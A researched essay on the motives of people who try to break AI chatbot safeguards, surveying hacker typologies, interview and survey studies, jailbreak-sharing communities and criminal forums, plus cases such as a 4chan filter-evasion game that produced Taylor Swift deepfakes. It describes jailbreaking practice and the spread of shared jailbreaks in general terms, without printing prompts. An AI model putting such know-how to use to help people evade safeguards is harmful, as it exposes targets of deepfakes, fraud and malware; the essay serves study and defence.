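# Motives of people who try to break AI safeguards

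## Safeguards, attackers and motives

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are computer programs that write text in reply to text. The companies that provide these chatbots block certain kinds of help, such as instructions for making weapons or malicious software. Some users try to get that help anyway, whether for amusement, to impress other people, to find weaknesses that the company can fix, to make money, to hurt someone, or because they think the block is wrong. Their requests often look the same whatever the motive.

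A safeguard is anything a provider adds to stop a model from giving certain kinds of help. A refusal is a response in which a model declines a request. A jailbreak is an attempt, or a reusable text, meant to make a model do what its safeguards block. An attacker is anyone who tries to get past a safeguard. The word comes from computer security and implies no ill will.

### The safeguards on a deployed model

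Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one provider's safeguards. A usage policy sets out what customers may do with the model. During training, the company teaches the model to decline help with harmful illegal activities and to distinguish discussion of a sensitive subject from an attempt to do damage. Once the model is in service, other models called classifiers check its conversations, each for one kind of violation. If a classifier flags a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions that change how the main model answers or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer. Staff warn account holders or, in severe cases, close their accounts. They also look for patterns across many conversations, since an influence operation may consist of messages that each look harmless.

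Developers call this layering defence-in-depth. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), they use it to limit the damage when a single safeguard fails. "Getting past the safeguards" can therefore mean several things. A person may overcome a refusal and then run into a filter, or get an answer today and lose the account tomorrow. Losing the account matters little to someone who wanted one funny screenshot, but it is a much bigger obstacle for someone who needs weeks of help.

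### Motive, goal, intent and skill

A motive is the reason a person makes an attempt, and a goal is the particular output or result they want. Inie, Stray and Derczynski make a similar distinction in *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), an interview study of people who attack language models. They define a goal as something in the future that a person can measure progress towards, and a motivation as the accumulated experience that makes the person want it. They also distinguish intrinsic motivation, doing something because it is interesting in itself, from extrinsic motivation, doing it for a reward such as money or recognition.

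Intent to harm means wanting someone to be hurt, or knowingly accepting that someone will be hurt in pursuit of another goal. Skill is what a person can do unaided. It may be in handling models or in the field where the person will use the output, and many people have only one of the two. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than without it.

Suppose four people ask the same chatbot for a recipe for an illegal drug, and each keeps trying after a refusal. One is playing a game. People told Inie and colleagues about dares such as getting a model to produce a drug recipe, and one interviewee had challenged friends and family to games like this. The player's goal is to get a recipe on the screen, and the motive is fun. The chemistry doesn't have to be right, because the player will never use the recipe.

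A paid tester wants the recipe as proof that a safeguard failed, and a record that helps the provider fix it. Attacking a system to find its weaknesses in this way is called red teaming. The tester earns money from it, but the job exists because someone wants the weaknesses fixed. In some fields, providers give such people approved access. OpenAI, for example, does this for cybersecurity work through a scheme called Trusted Access.

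The third person sells chatbots advertised as having no restrictions, and wants the recipe to show customers that the product works. The motive is money, and the seller may not wish anyone harm. But a seller who knows that customers use the product to cause harm, and keeps selling it, accepts that harm for the sake of the income, which amounts to intent to harm even though harm is not the motive.

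Only the would-be producer needs the recipe to work, and for that, skill in chemistry matters far more than skill with chatbots. A novice may be unable to tell whether the model's answer is correct, and a trained chemist may get nothing from the model that they couldn't already get without it. The producer's request could do the most direct damage of the four, but the motive is probably money or a personal supply, with no particular wish to hurt anyone.

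Criminal law also distinguishes motive from intent. In a brief from the mid-2000s, the Australian Institute of Criminology explained that, under Australian laws modelled on the Cybercrime Act 2001, a person who alters data on someone else's computer commits an offence if they intend harm or inconvenience or are reckless about causing it. Curiosity is therefore no defence. The institute's example of curiosity with unexpected consequences is the Morris worm, a self-spreading program that partly disabled the internet in 1988.

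### From hacker typologies to six motives

Criminologists and security specialists classified computer hackers' motives long before chatbots existed. Max Kilger and colleagues proposed one of the best-known lists in 2004: money, entertainment, ego, cause, entrance to social groups and status, or MEECES for short. The name plays on MICE (money, ideology, compromise and ego), a list that American counterintelligence used for the motives of spies. The Australian Institute of Criminology found the MEECES list easy to remember but said that fitting it to the acronym had given intellectual curiosity too little prominence.

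Rogers (2005), in *The Development of a Meaningful Hacker Taxonomy*, sorted people instead of reasons. His eight types are:

- novices, who run other people's tools for thrills and acceptance
- cyber-punks, who want media attention and sometimes money
- internals, mostly disgruntled employees out for revenge
- petty thieves
- virus writers, whom he included only as a placeholder
- the old guard, who have deep technical skill and hack out of curiosity
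- professional criminals
- information warriors, whose work is attack or defence for a state and whose motive is patriotism

Rogers placed the eight types on a circular diagram. Types with similar motives sit near each other, and more skilled types sit further from the centre. He suggested that political activists might be a ninth type. He had not tested the scheme and offered it as a starting point for tests.

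Later work gives some reason to doubt that people fall so neatly into types. In a 2014 master's thesis, *Exploiting the digital frontier*, McBrayer combined Rogers's taxonomy with three others and surveyed about 120 people, recruited through referrals from other participants. The categories overlapped in both behaviour and motives. Old-guard hacking was associated mainly with signs of addiction, whereas Rogers had linked it to curiosity. This is weak evidence against Rogers because the sample was small and the respondents described themselves, but it is one of the few tests available. *Hacker types, motivations and strategies* (Chng, Lu and colleagues, 2022) merged eleven earlier typologies from three decades into thirteen types and seven motivations, and stressed that hackers often have several motivations at once.

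One person may have several motives, so the six categories below classify the reasons for an attempt rather than the people who make it. The test for each motive, in the third column, is what change in circumstances would end the attempts, because people who send identical requests may differ sharply in what would make them quit.

| Motive | What the person wants | What would make this person stop? | Nearest label in MEECES or in Rogers |
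|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity and play | To see what happens, or to win a game | Solving the puzzle, or getting bored with it | Entertainment, ego; old guard |
| Status | Recognition from other people | Losing the audience | Status, entrance to social groups; novices, cyber-punks |
| Objection to refusals | An answer that the person thinks the model should have given | A model that simply answers | Cause; political activists |
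| Security research | A weakness that somebody can fix | A repaired flaw, or the end of permission to test | None |
| Profit | Money, or something worth money | Costs that exceed the takings | Money; petty thieves, professional criminals |
| Intent to cause serious harm | Help in hurting people | Abandoning the plan; failure with one model may only send the person to another | None in MEECES; internals come closest |

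Security research has become more respectable since the older lists of motives were written. The Australian institute classed "testing computer security" as a justification, alongside vigilantism. It said a court could infer criminal intent more readily from testing, vengeance or terrorism than from monetary gain. Anthropic now runs a bug bounty, a programme that rewards outsiders for testing its defences. But a person who claims to be testing may still be using that as an excuse for something else.

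People who try to break AI safeguards because they object to refusals only loosely resemble earlier hackers with a cause, who attacked companies or governments they opposed. A chatbot user who resents a refusal may have no cause beyond getting an answer to their question.

*Characterising Cybercriminals* (Edwards, Williams and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on computer offenders, lists seventeen studies that support revenge as a motive, compared with twelve for money and seven for curiosity. But revenge has no row of its own in the table because people who attack a chatbot seldom hold a grudge against it. Someone who wants revenge on a former partner or employer may use a model as a tool, and if they intend serious harm, the attempt belongs in the last row.

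The larger change since those typologies is that more people can take part. Rogers's novices had to find and run a tool kit. Inie and colleagues point out that attacking a language model takes only ordinary language and no computing knowledge, and that most people who can read the output can judge the result. The second point applies better to dares than to crimes, because anyone can see that a model has produced a chemical recipe, but it takes a chemist to tell whether the recipe would work. Still, motives are less closely tied to levels of skill than they were, since a bored teenager, an angry customer and a professional thief can all start from the same text box. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the company's investigators had stopped treating technical sophistication as a reliable sign of who was behind a cyber operation.

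### How motives become known

Nobody can observe a motive directly, and each way of inferring one overrepresents some motives. Interviews and public posts show the reasons people are willing to admit. Company investigations and court files cover only cases that somebody already thought bad enough to pursue.

**Self-report** is the simplest way to study motives, but people hide bad ones. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewees were unlikely to disclose illegal activity. The Australian institute cites a warning from the criminologists Grabosky and Smith that hackers' own explanations tend to be self-serving. Some of these explanations may be sincere. In what criminologists call neutralisation, offenders bring their beliefs into line with their conduct, for example by deciding that nobody got hurt or that the victim deserved it, so the reason they give in an interview may have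 formed after the act.

Anonymity makes it easier both to be honest and to boast. Edwards and colleagues cite a survey in which 26% of respondents claimed to have broken into the sites of secret agencies. In another survey, researchers contacted 59,009 account holders of services that knock websites offline for a fee, and got at least partial answers from 821. When asked to rate their own skill from 1 to 10, respondents chose 10 most often, followed by 1. A Russian study handled this better by giving respondents simple tests of their technical knowledge, but there is no equally simple test for a motive. In *Hackers' Motivations*, Madarie (2017) asked a sample of male hackers to rate their reasons. They rated intellectual challenge and curiosity highest, which are also among the least embarrassing answers to give.

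The wording of survey questions also matters, because many people who have argued with a chatbot's refusal would never call it a jailbreak. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, a survey of UK adults, Grosse and Ebert (2025) therefore asked first whether a chatbot had refused a task, then whether the person had tried to get the answer anyway. This catches more people but also counts some very mild behaviour.

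**Public posts and forum records.** People who post their jailbreaks want readers, so a sample of posters will contain too many who care about status or enjoy sharing. Inie and colleagues began with the people most active in online discussions and asked them for further names. That was a sensible way to find experts, but it could not reach fraudsters who keep quiet or office workers who tried a jailbreak once. Criminal forums attract a different group, whose members write for each other rather than for researchers. But sellers there are advertising, and buyers seldom explain their motives. Edwards and colleagues found that studies of forum data had mostly looked at markets and the effects of police action, and much less at why members took part.

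**Providers' account investigations.** A provider can see what a person asked for, over weeks if necessary, without relying on anyone's memory. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes how investigators detect suspicious activity, work out what the person was doing, and identify who is behind it "where the evidence allows". Motive is harder to establish than identity because account holders may lie to the model about their purpose, and the provider usually can't see what they do after they leave the chat. In a case from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025), investigators could see what an actor was trying to achieve but did not know whether the actor had succeeded.

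Providers also publish only a small and unusual selection of cases. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel. Its larger study, *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), covers 832 banned accounts, limited to those with enough detail to analyse. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024 alone, according to its *Platform Security* (2025) page. Some bans are mistaken. Anthropic later disclosed that it received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025. The true number of mistakes could be higher, since some people who wrongly lose an account will not appeal.

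**Police and court records.** Case files can reveal motives that no one would post about. A Dutch study of eleven police investigations, which Edwards and colleagues summarise, found suspects who wanted money or revenge, but also some who were paying off debts, had been coerced, or treated the crime as a hobby. But such files cover only some offenders. Prosecutions for computer crime are few, the most capable offenders may never face one, and the choice of suspects can reflect what the police were looking for more than who was involved. Courts also have limited use for motive. Under the Australian laws described above, a prosecutor has to establish intent or recklessness, but can win without finding out why the person did it.

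## Curiosity and play

People who attack a model out of curiosity or play want to see what it will do and have no further use for the output. A curious person wants to find out whether the model can produce a certain response, while a player wants to win or to laugh. In practice, the two motives are hard to separate. Fortune (2023) reported that Alex Albert, who ran an early website for sharing jailbreaks, compared getting a blocked answer to unlocking the next level of a video game. In a milder example, the Mastodon user dusoft (2026) asked a company's customer support chatbot for a story. The chatbot declined because the request was unrelated to the company's services, but the user soon got it to tell a pirate story.

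Curiosity about a subject is a different motive from curiosity about the model. Someone who asks how a certain poison works, and argues when the chatbot refuses, wants the information and might be just as satisfied with a library book. Someone who breaks safeguards as a game wants the challenge, so neither a book nor a model that simply answered would satisfy them.

Two other motives are close to curiosity. Some of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed made art with the models, so they had a use for the output. Many worried about what might happen if nobody tested the models openly. Inie and colleagues count this worry as an intrinsic motivation, alongside curiosity and fun. But a worried tester wants people to know about a flaw and wants it fixed, which is closer to a security researcher's motive. Their finding that most interviewees had mainly intrinsic motives therefore covers more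 than play.

### What enthusiasts said

Inie and colleagues interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, and published the study in PLOS ONE in January 2025. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Most (more than 14) attacked models in their own time. The researchers largely avoided exact counts because they wanted to map the range of reasons, not measure how common each one was.

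Most interviewees said they tried to break safeguards simply for fun. One of them asked a model to write a fight between two fictional characters, but it wrote a scene in which they sat in the woods and discussed their feelings, which the interviewee found much more entertaining than a fight. People who do this for fun can enjoy an attempt that fails, unlike those who need a particular output. The dares people set each other ranged from getting a model to explain tax evasion to getting instructions for raising the dead or turning the world into paper clips.

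Out of curiosity, people sometimes spent longer on an attack than they had planned. One interviewee described a kind of trance, in which an hour or two would go by on something they hadn't meant to try. Apart from the professionals, most interviewees estimated that they spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, and occasionally a day if they intended to write about it. These estimates are from memory and cover single attacks, so they don't show how much time an enthusiast spends over a month. Most interviewees kept no organised record of what they had tried, though many thought they should. Records matter more for paid testers, whose clients need to know exactly what went wrong.

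The study is out of date as a guide to models. Interviewees saw methods stop working from one week to the next during the research, and Inie and colleagues call their findings a snapshot of the period. Dolan (2025), in *LLM red teamers*, quotes Inie as acknowledging that newer models tend to make older attacks obsolete, but saying that people's strategies and reasoning carry over much better. Their motives probably carry over too, since a puzzle can be fun whichever model it involves. The time estimates are less likely to hold. Stronger safeguards might make players spend longer on each attack or give up sooner, and we can't tell which from interviews done in 2022.

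The interviews also can't establish that people who play with models are generally well-meaning, because Inie and colleagues recruited people who shared their attacks openly and included the absence of malice in their definition of the activity. The sample has few women. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to an interview.

### How common it is among ordinary users

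Grosse and Ebert surveyed people who had never thought of themselves as attackers. In June and July 2024 they screened 3,270 UK adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender and ethnicity, and found 1,166 who used a chatbot at least once a week. After removing incomplete and careless responses, they had 906 people.

Among these weekly users in 2024, trying again was the usual reaction to a refusal. Of the 351 who remembered a chatbot refusing a request, 231 (about two-thirds) had tried to get the output anyway, about half of them once and the rest several times. The 231 make up 25% of the weekly users, or 28% of those who answered the question about refusals.

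The three reasons on the form were about equally popular:

| Reason for trying to get a refused output | People who chose it |
|---|---|
| To explore the chatbot's capabilities or boundaries | 129 |
| Fun or entertainment | 121 |
| To obtain specific information | 120 |

People could choose more than one reason. Of the 231 people, 65 chose two and 38 chose all three. Grosse and Ebert report that 191 people had a single motive, but the other totals leave only 126, so the higher figure seems to include those who chose two. Of the 120 people who wanted information, 38 also chose the other two reasons, so at most 82 wanted information alone. Subtracting those 82 and the two people who wrote in their own reasons leaves at least 147 people, or about 64%, who were exploring, having fun or both.

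These answers don't measure malice, because the form offered only those three reasons and a space marked "Other". Someone who wanted information to hurt a former partner could truthfully have ticked "to obtain desired information", and a security researcher could have ticked the box for exploring boundaries. Only two people are reported to have added their own reasons. One wanted help with a gory scene in a book, and the other thought the chatbot had misunderstood an innocent request. Both reasons had more to do with objecting to a refusal than with play. The list of reasons was also a little improvised, since Grosse and Ebert started with two and added boundary-testing after volunteers who tried out the questionnaire suggested it.

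Men made up 57% of the weekly users but 73% of those who had tried to get past a refusal. People who rated themselves as good with chatbots were also more likely to have tried. But when Grosse and Ebert combined these and other characteristics in one statistical model, the model could not predict who would try. People's reasons for trying also did not differ reliably by age or gender. These results would therefore give a provider little help in identifying playful users from customer profiles.

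Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since, but Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) has newer data on play in general. In February 2026, 25% of US adults said they had used chatbots for fun or entertainment. Most of that use presumably involves no safeguards, but the figure suggests that many people might push a little further if a chatbot refused to go along with a joke.

### What novices can manage

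Enthusiasm would matter less if only experts could act on it. In *Don't Listen To Me*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested whether novices could too, using 92 people who had used ChatGPT before. Participants rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10. The researchers classed the half who gave themselves 5 or less as novices and the other half as experts, although few of the experts rated themselves 8 or above.

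The researchers asked everyone to make GPT-3.5, a model that then powered ChatGPT, produce a believable fake news story. Participants could try as often as they liked and stop whenever they wanted. The researchers then graded the model's responses by hand, on a scale from a refusal to a detailed answer.

Many novices succeeded, and some used more varied approaches than the experts did. Yu and colleagues suspect that novices had seen fewer existing jailbreaks to copy. But some novices got only refusals, and experts were more likely to get detailed answers and to succeed repeatedly. Expertise helped, so the abstract's description of users as often succeeding "regardless of their expertise" is true only in the sense that both groups had successes. Letting half of the participants use ChatGPT as an assistant made no statistically significant difference.

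The participants made at least 766 failed attempts, an average of more than eight each, which is fairly persistent for people with no personal interest in fake news. But each of them received a $15 gift card and knew that researchers were recording the session, so the number is weak evidence of how long a bored person at home would continue. The study measures what people can do when someone gives them a goal, but not why anyone would choose that goal. It also used one old model and one easy task with a result that anyone who reads the news can judge.

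Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* describes a later competition in which 52 ordinary users submitted 75 prompts designed to make chatbots give biased answers. When the researchers tried the prompts on several models, 53 of them produced similar results again. The researchers concluded that everyday users' intuitive approaches worked as well as experts' technical ones. This supports the idea that a curious amateur can find real faults, but it doesn't show that amateurs can get dangerous help, because a model may give a biased answer to a question that no safeguard was meant to block.

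### Whether curiosity is harmless

Curiosity is easy to defend when nobody else sees the result. One person whom Inie and colleagues interviewed argued that making a private chatbot say something rude is no big deal if you are the only one reading it. The researchers add that someone who has spent twenty messages trying to get a model to produce an insult is unlikely to be shocked by it. The pirate story was even milder and seems unlikely to have hurt anyone.

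Keeping a reply private does not prevent all harm, though. A secret, such as somebody's personal details, is exposed as soon as one unauthorised person reads it. A private reply can also hurt the reader. When another interviewee tested a counselling model by describing some fairly ordinary problems, the model suggested suicide. That person was looking for faults, but a tester with real troubles might have taken the reply very differently.

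Providers may also struggle to tell private play from a real attack. Grosse and Ebert doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of what their respondents did, and think "exploring a new technology" may fit better. They suggest that providers might not need to defend strictly against every attempt, and could in some cases offer an experimental mode with looser limits. That would suit people who want to see what a model can do. It might do less for people who enjoy beating a restriction, since they would probably lose that enjoyment once the restriction was removed.

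A player who publishes a successful jailbreak, whether to help others or for recognition, no longer controls who uses it. Yu and colleagues collected 448 jailbreaks from websites and forums, including Albert's site, and 41 of the experts in their experiment tried to imitate existing ones. Somebody with worse intentions could do the same. But the provider can also learn from a published jailbreak what to fix. Inie and colleagues found that many of the techniques they had recorded no longer worked on popular models, partly because enthusiasts had shared them so openly. Whether a published jailbreak does more good than harm therefore depends a good deal on how quickly the provider fixes the flaw and how many people copy the method before then.

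Some chatbots and image generators publish what they produce, so a prank on the system also affects its audience. An interviewee told Inie and colleagues about a website that generated illustrated stories for children. After the interviewee explained a weakness in the site to someone else, that person attacked the site, and it began producing pictures of people with their heads cut off.

A much larger case began on 4chan, an anonymous message board. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across social media. CBS News' *Fake and graphic images of Taylor Swift started with AI challenge* reports that Graphika, a firm that analyses social networks, traced them to a 4chan thread whose users made a game of getting past the filters on image generators. The images moved to the messaging service Telegram and then to X. The Star's *Taylor Swift deepfakes originated from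 AI challenge, report says* (2024) reports that people viewed one picture over 45 million times in the 17 hours before it disappeared from X. Swift was not the community's most frequent target, and Graphika warned that anyone could become a target, including schoolchildren.

The players showed more persistence than the enthusiasts of 2022 had reported. Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* (2024) describes daily competitions that went on for weeks. Players normally lose interest once they solve a puzzle, but a daily competition keeps giving them new ones. Graphika's analysts found that the group regarded new restrictions as just another obstacle, so a better filter may give players like these a harder challenge to attempt.

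This was probably not only play. Bloomberg reported that the ultimate goal was to make sexual images of famous women, and people who cared only about beating a filter could have picked a target that humiliated nobody. It is also convenient to believe that your own conduct was just a game. But even if every participant was sincerely playing, anyone who makes and posts such an image can foresee that it will hurt the woman in it. Knowingly accepting that hurt is intent to harm, even when the motive is play.

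A company may connect a chatbot to its customer files or payroll and rely on the model to refuse improper questions. An employee who would never break into the payroll system might still ask the chatbot what a colleague earns, and ask again after a refusal. If the second attempt works, the colleague has lost some privacy, even if the employee was only curious and tells no one.

Grosse and Ebert raise this risk because so many of their respondents had tried to get past refusals. They argue that companies need technical limits that give employees only the information they need for their work, and should perhaps not use chatbots at all where a jailbreak could expose sensitive data. They report no case of an employee exposing data this way. They also did not ask whether respondents' attempts took place at work, where some people may hold back because their employer could read the logs. Limiting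 access would still help however many employees are curious, because a chatbot cannot reveal a colleague's salary if it cannot retrieve it for the person asking.

**Accidental attack code.** A novice might also ask a model for malicious code just to see whether it will write any, and end up with code that works. The code does no harm until somebody runs it against someone else's system. But a curious novice may well want to know if it works, and may not realise how far it could spread. Connecting chatbots to other software makes it easier to go from text to action. Of the 601 people in the Grosse and Ebert survey who used chatbots at work, 142 had given one access to another program, most often office software, a calendar or email.

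*One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the closest real case. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer rather than a novice, wanted to steer his new DJI robot vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. An AI coding assistant helped him work out how the machine communicated with the manufacturer's servers, and there are no reports that he broke an AI safeguard. According to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*, the login details for his own vacuum turned out to work for nearly 7,000 others in 24 countries, and gave him access to their live cameras, microphones and maps of people's homes.

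The fault was in DJI's servers, and Azdoufal knew enough to recognise it. He was head of AI at a property management company, and TechSpot reports that he demonstrated the problem to The Verge, a news site. A beginner might not have understood what the app had given access to, or might have kept looking. The case is good evidence that playful tinkering with AI can expose strangers without anyone intending it, but it is weak evidence about jailbreaks. A stricter refusal policy on the coding assistant might not have prevented it, because an assistant has little reason to refuse to help someone steer their own vacuum cleaner.

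## Status in online communities

People who attack models for status want others to recognise what they have done or to accept them as members of a group. Their attempts can look exactly like those of someone who is only curious. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the person would bother if nobody else could see the result. A curious person would still want to see the model's reply, but a status seeker would lose interest or at least put in much less work.

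Performers are hard to classify with this test. Inie and colleagues interviewed someone who used to do improvised comedy and who described publishing an exchange, seeing the response and talking to the people who responded as one cycle of play. This person might well stop if the audience left, but partly because there would be nobody to play with. The 4chan contests are also borderline. The anonymous winners could not easily carry a reputation from one day to the next, though approval on the day may have been enough to motivate them.

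Security researchers also need somebody to see the result, because a provider can't fix a flaw it doesn't know about. A better test of whether they seek status is whether they would mind if the result appeared under someone else's name. People who mainly want the flaw repaired might be annoyed, but they would still get what they wanted. Job seekers are harder to classify. One interviewee hoped to be hired to attack models, so recognition was partly a route to an income, and the motive was closer to profit.

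Nobody seems to have tried the visibility test on jailbreakers directly. Many of the interviewees mentioned social credit or attention on social media, but only after the researchers asked about outside rewards. Their answers don't show how much less they would have done in private.

### What earns recognition

Jailbreaking a new model quickly counts for a lot in these communities. Dataconomy's *New OpenAI models are jailbroken on day 1* (2025) reports that the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced success on X almost as soon as OpenAI's gpt-oss models came out. OpenAI had just opened a $500,000 challenge for people who reported new risks in the same models. Posting in public instead of reporting privately fits a wish for recognition, but someone who objected to safeguards on principle might have done the same.

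Anyone who wants to be first to jailbreak a model has to attack new ones, preferably famous ones, since few readers care about a jailbreak for an obscure or outdated chatbot. In 2023, though, audience size may have mattered more than novelty. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examined FlowGPT, a website that asked people to name the target model when they uploaded a prompt. About 90% of the jailbreaks there were for GPT-3.5, which anyone could use for free, and less than 3% were for the newer GPT-4.

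Originality also earns respect. Inie and colleagues found that their interviewees refused to take credit for other people's ideas. One of them, who had written a widely read post about jailbreaks, stressed that most of the examples came from others, whose names were visible in the pictures. This norm is easy to enforce in a small group, and another interviewee estimated that the active group on Twitter had at most a dozen people.

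The audience has grown since then. Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI Pliny the Liberator*, a podcast interview with two prominent jailbreakers, puts one Discord server's membership at 40,000. Both guests had their voices altered for the recording, evidently because they wanted an audience for their work without revealing who they were. This suggests that people can gain recognition under a pseudonym just as well as under a legal name.

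A striking screenshot also helps a person gain status. When Inie and colleagues did their interviews, the community shared most of its knowledge as screenshots scattered around the internet. A screenshot makes an impression in seconds, but it doesn't show how many attempts the person made, whether the chatbot's reply is correct, or whether the model would produce it again. This gives people a reason to pick subjects that look shocking at a glance. Several interviewees doubted that the replies that got the most press and public attention, such as offensive language, were the most harmful.

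The same doubt arose over a much more capable model in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against its use in cyberattacks. Schneier's *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) says the restriction lasted less than a week. But Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* reports that the company rejected one researcher's public claim, saying the demonstration had not bypassed the model's safety classifiers. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the matter down, but a reply can look forbidden without giving anyone dangerous help.

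Anthropic and several other companies have since begun to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Newsletter 104* lists its four criteria as capability gain (how much more an attacker can do), breadth (across how many tasks), ease of weaponization (how easily they could turn the result into an attack) and discoverability (how easily other people could find the method). Being first, original or shocking doesn't raise a jailbreak's score. Breadth does, and jailbreakers also admire it, since a jailbreak that works on many models and subjects is more impressive than one that works once.

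Readers also want jailbreaks they can use themselves. Shen and colleagues found that comments under shared jailbreaks often focused on whether the jailbreaks worked. Visitors to JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreaks, could vote on how effective each one was. A poster who wants approval in such places has a reason to test a jailbreak and publish its full text instead of a screenshot of the result.

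### How long people keep posting

Shen and colleagues also have the best figures on how often people post, although the data are now three years old. They collected 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and websites, and in public datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 of these as jailbreaks, mostly because users had labelled them that way. Of the 7,308 accounts that shared any prompts, 803 posted at least one jailbreak.

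Of the 803 accounts, 632 (79%) posted a jailbreak only once. Another 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and averaged nine jailbreaks each. Their total was about 250, so fewer than 4% of the accounts supplied roughly 18% of the collection. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks over 250 days, or about one a week, on three Discord servers. Its owner also joined discussions of jailbreaking and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models.

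Shen and colleagues infer that most contributors were amateurs because many posted only once. That is plausible, but how often someone posts is a poor measure of skill. An expert who wanted to sell jailbreaks, or keep them working, would have good reason not to post any.

Some of the 632 may also have had more than a passing interest. Someone may spend weeks on a jailbreak before posting it, or post one and keep making them privately for a year. Others may read and comment every day but rarely have anything new to contribute. Somebody who used one name on Reddit and another on Discord could also appear in the data as two people who each posted once.

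The data collection period makes persistence look rarer than it was. Collection ended in December 2023, so nobody who started after mid-September could have reached 100 days. This probably affected many people, because websites supplied more than 75% of new jailbreaks from September onwards, and 254 of the accounts were on FlowGPT alone. The data for one Discord server cover only March and April 2023. However, someone who stayed active for 100 days did not necessarily work on jailbreaks for all or even most of that time.

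If people posted jailbreaks for status, someone who posted only once may have got the applause they wanted, or may have given up because nobody noticed. Shen and colleagues give some indirect evidence that being ignored was common. They sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording, about 91% of which had fewer than nine members. On average, these small families lasted 42 days and involved two accounts, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24. The researchers suggest that people share and adapt jailbreaks that work, while the rest soon disappear. But they did not check whether individual posters were more likely to return after a warm reception, which would be needed to study status as a motive.

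Some groups preferred a smaller audience. One family of jailbreaks that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. In the comments, the researchers found members asking each other not to repost the jailbreaks in public, to avoid detection. Those members could still earn respect from the group, and sharing a secret may have strengthened their sense of belonging. Public posts therefore give an incomplete picture of people who want status, even though wanting to be seen is part of the motive.

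Newer membership figures, such as the 40,000 on one server, don't show how many people post or how long they stay. Nobody appears to have published a count like Shen and colleagues' for 2025 or 2026.

### Respect on criminal forums

People on criminal forums also want recognition, but do not always get it for the same things. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) analysed discussions of AI on cybercrime forums from late 2022 to July 2026. Technical mastery still brings a good reputation there, although most of the business now runs on ready-made tools. Members look down on "skids", beginners who use other people's tools without understanding them.

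On hacking forums, a person who relies on AI risks being treated as a "skid" (script kiddie), an unskilled hacker who depends on other people's tools. When one member posted a guide to disguising malware with a chatbot's help, another mocked it, replying that if this was the next generation of malware, a security analyst could do a day's work in an hour. Hobbyists may see getting a model to produce malicious code as an achievement in itself, but more experienced forum members judge the code, and someone who boasts about a poor result can lose standing.

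Hughes and colleagues found that members disagree about whether using AI is lazy. Earlier research had found more agreement about paying for a ready-made attack service, which many members dismissed as not real hacking. Those who defend AI often argue that only people who can already program will get anything useful out of it, an argument that lets them use the new tools while still treating skill as the basis for respect. One member described jailbreaking as a form of social engineering, the hackers' term for manipulating people into giving up information or access, which is a skill that hackers already admire.

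By 2026, attitudes to AI-written code differed between forums. Where members cared most about programming, using it remained controversial, and many claimed to recognise it by its style. On fraud forums, coding assistants had become normal. People there were more likely to talk about sales and advertising than about the craft of hacking, and fraudsters who wanted customers had little reason to care about impressing programmers.

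AI has also made it easier to fake expertise. Some forum members tried to build a reputation by posting long chatbot-written explanations of basic security concepts. This irritated other members, who valued skill and company, and made the posters less welcome. One member complained that a poster had changed their username and started using AI to pass for a cryptocurrency expert. Another said they came to the forum for human interaction and could find a chatbot elsewhere.

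Much of the talk about dark AI services, chatbots sold to criminals as having no restrictions, seems to be a pastime. Community members excitedly posted conversations in which a chatbot discussed crime, mostly in very general terms, and speculated at length about the future of AI-driven hacking. Few described doing anything useful with these chatbots. Hughes and colleagues compare this with other ways newcomers act out being hackers, such as buying trivial hacking tools or installing Kali Linux, an operating system for security testing. They argue that new members value friendships and a sense of identity as much as knowledge.

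Someone who asks a chatbot about malware and shares the reply on a criminal forum may therefore want to belong more than to attack anyone, but it would be risky to assume so in any particular case. The researchers could not see private messages or invitation-only groups, and they acknowledge that people who use AI effectively may keep quiet about it. Many people also learn cybercrime through social contact, so a newcomer who joins for the company may learn it too.

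### The case for and against publishing

A status seeker may not misuse a jailbreak but, like a player, loses control of it by publishing it. Readers reward jailbreaks that are easy to copy and work reliably, and these qualities also make misuse by others more likely. A screenshot of the result, without the text that produced it, would earn some credit and help imitators much less, but it may not satisfy readers who want to try the jailbreak themselves.

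Publishing jailbreaks can also attract new attackers. One interviewee in Inie and colleagues' study had received a single complaint about their posts, from someone who said that publicity was turning jailbreaks into "a new passion" and wished the interviewee had never written about them. No other interviewee mentioned criticism, though this may have more to do with who reads such posts than with the merits of writing them.

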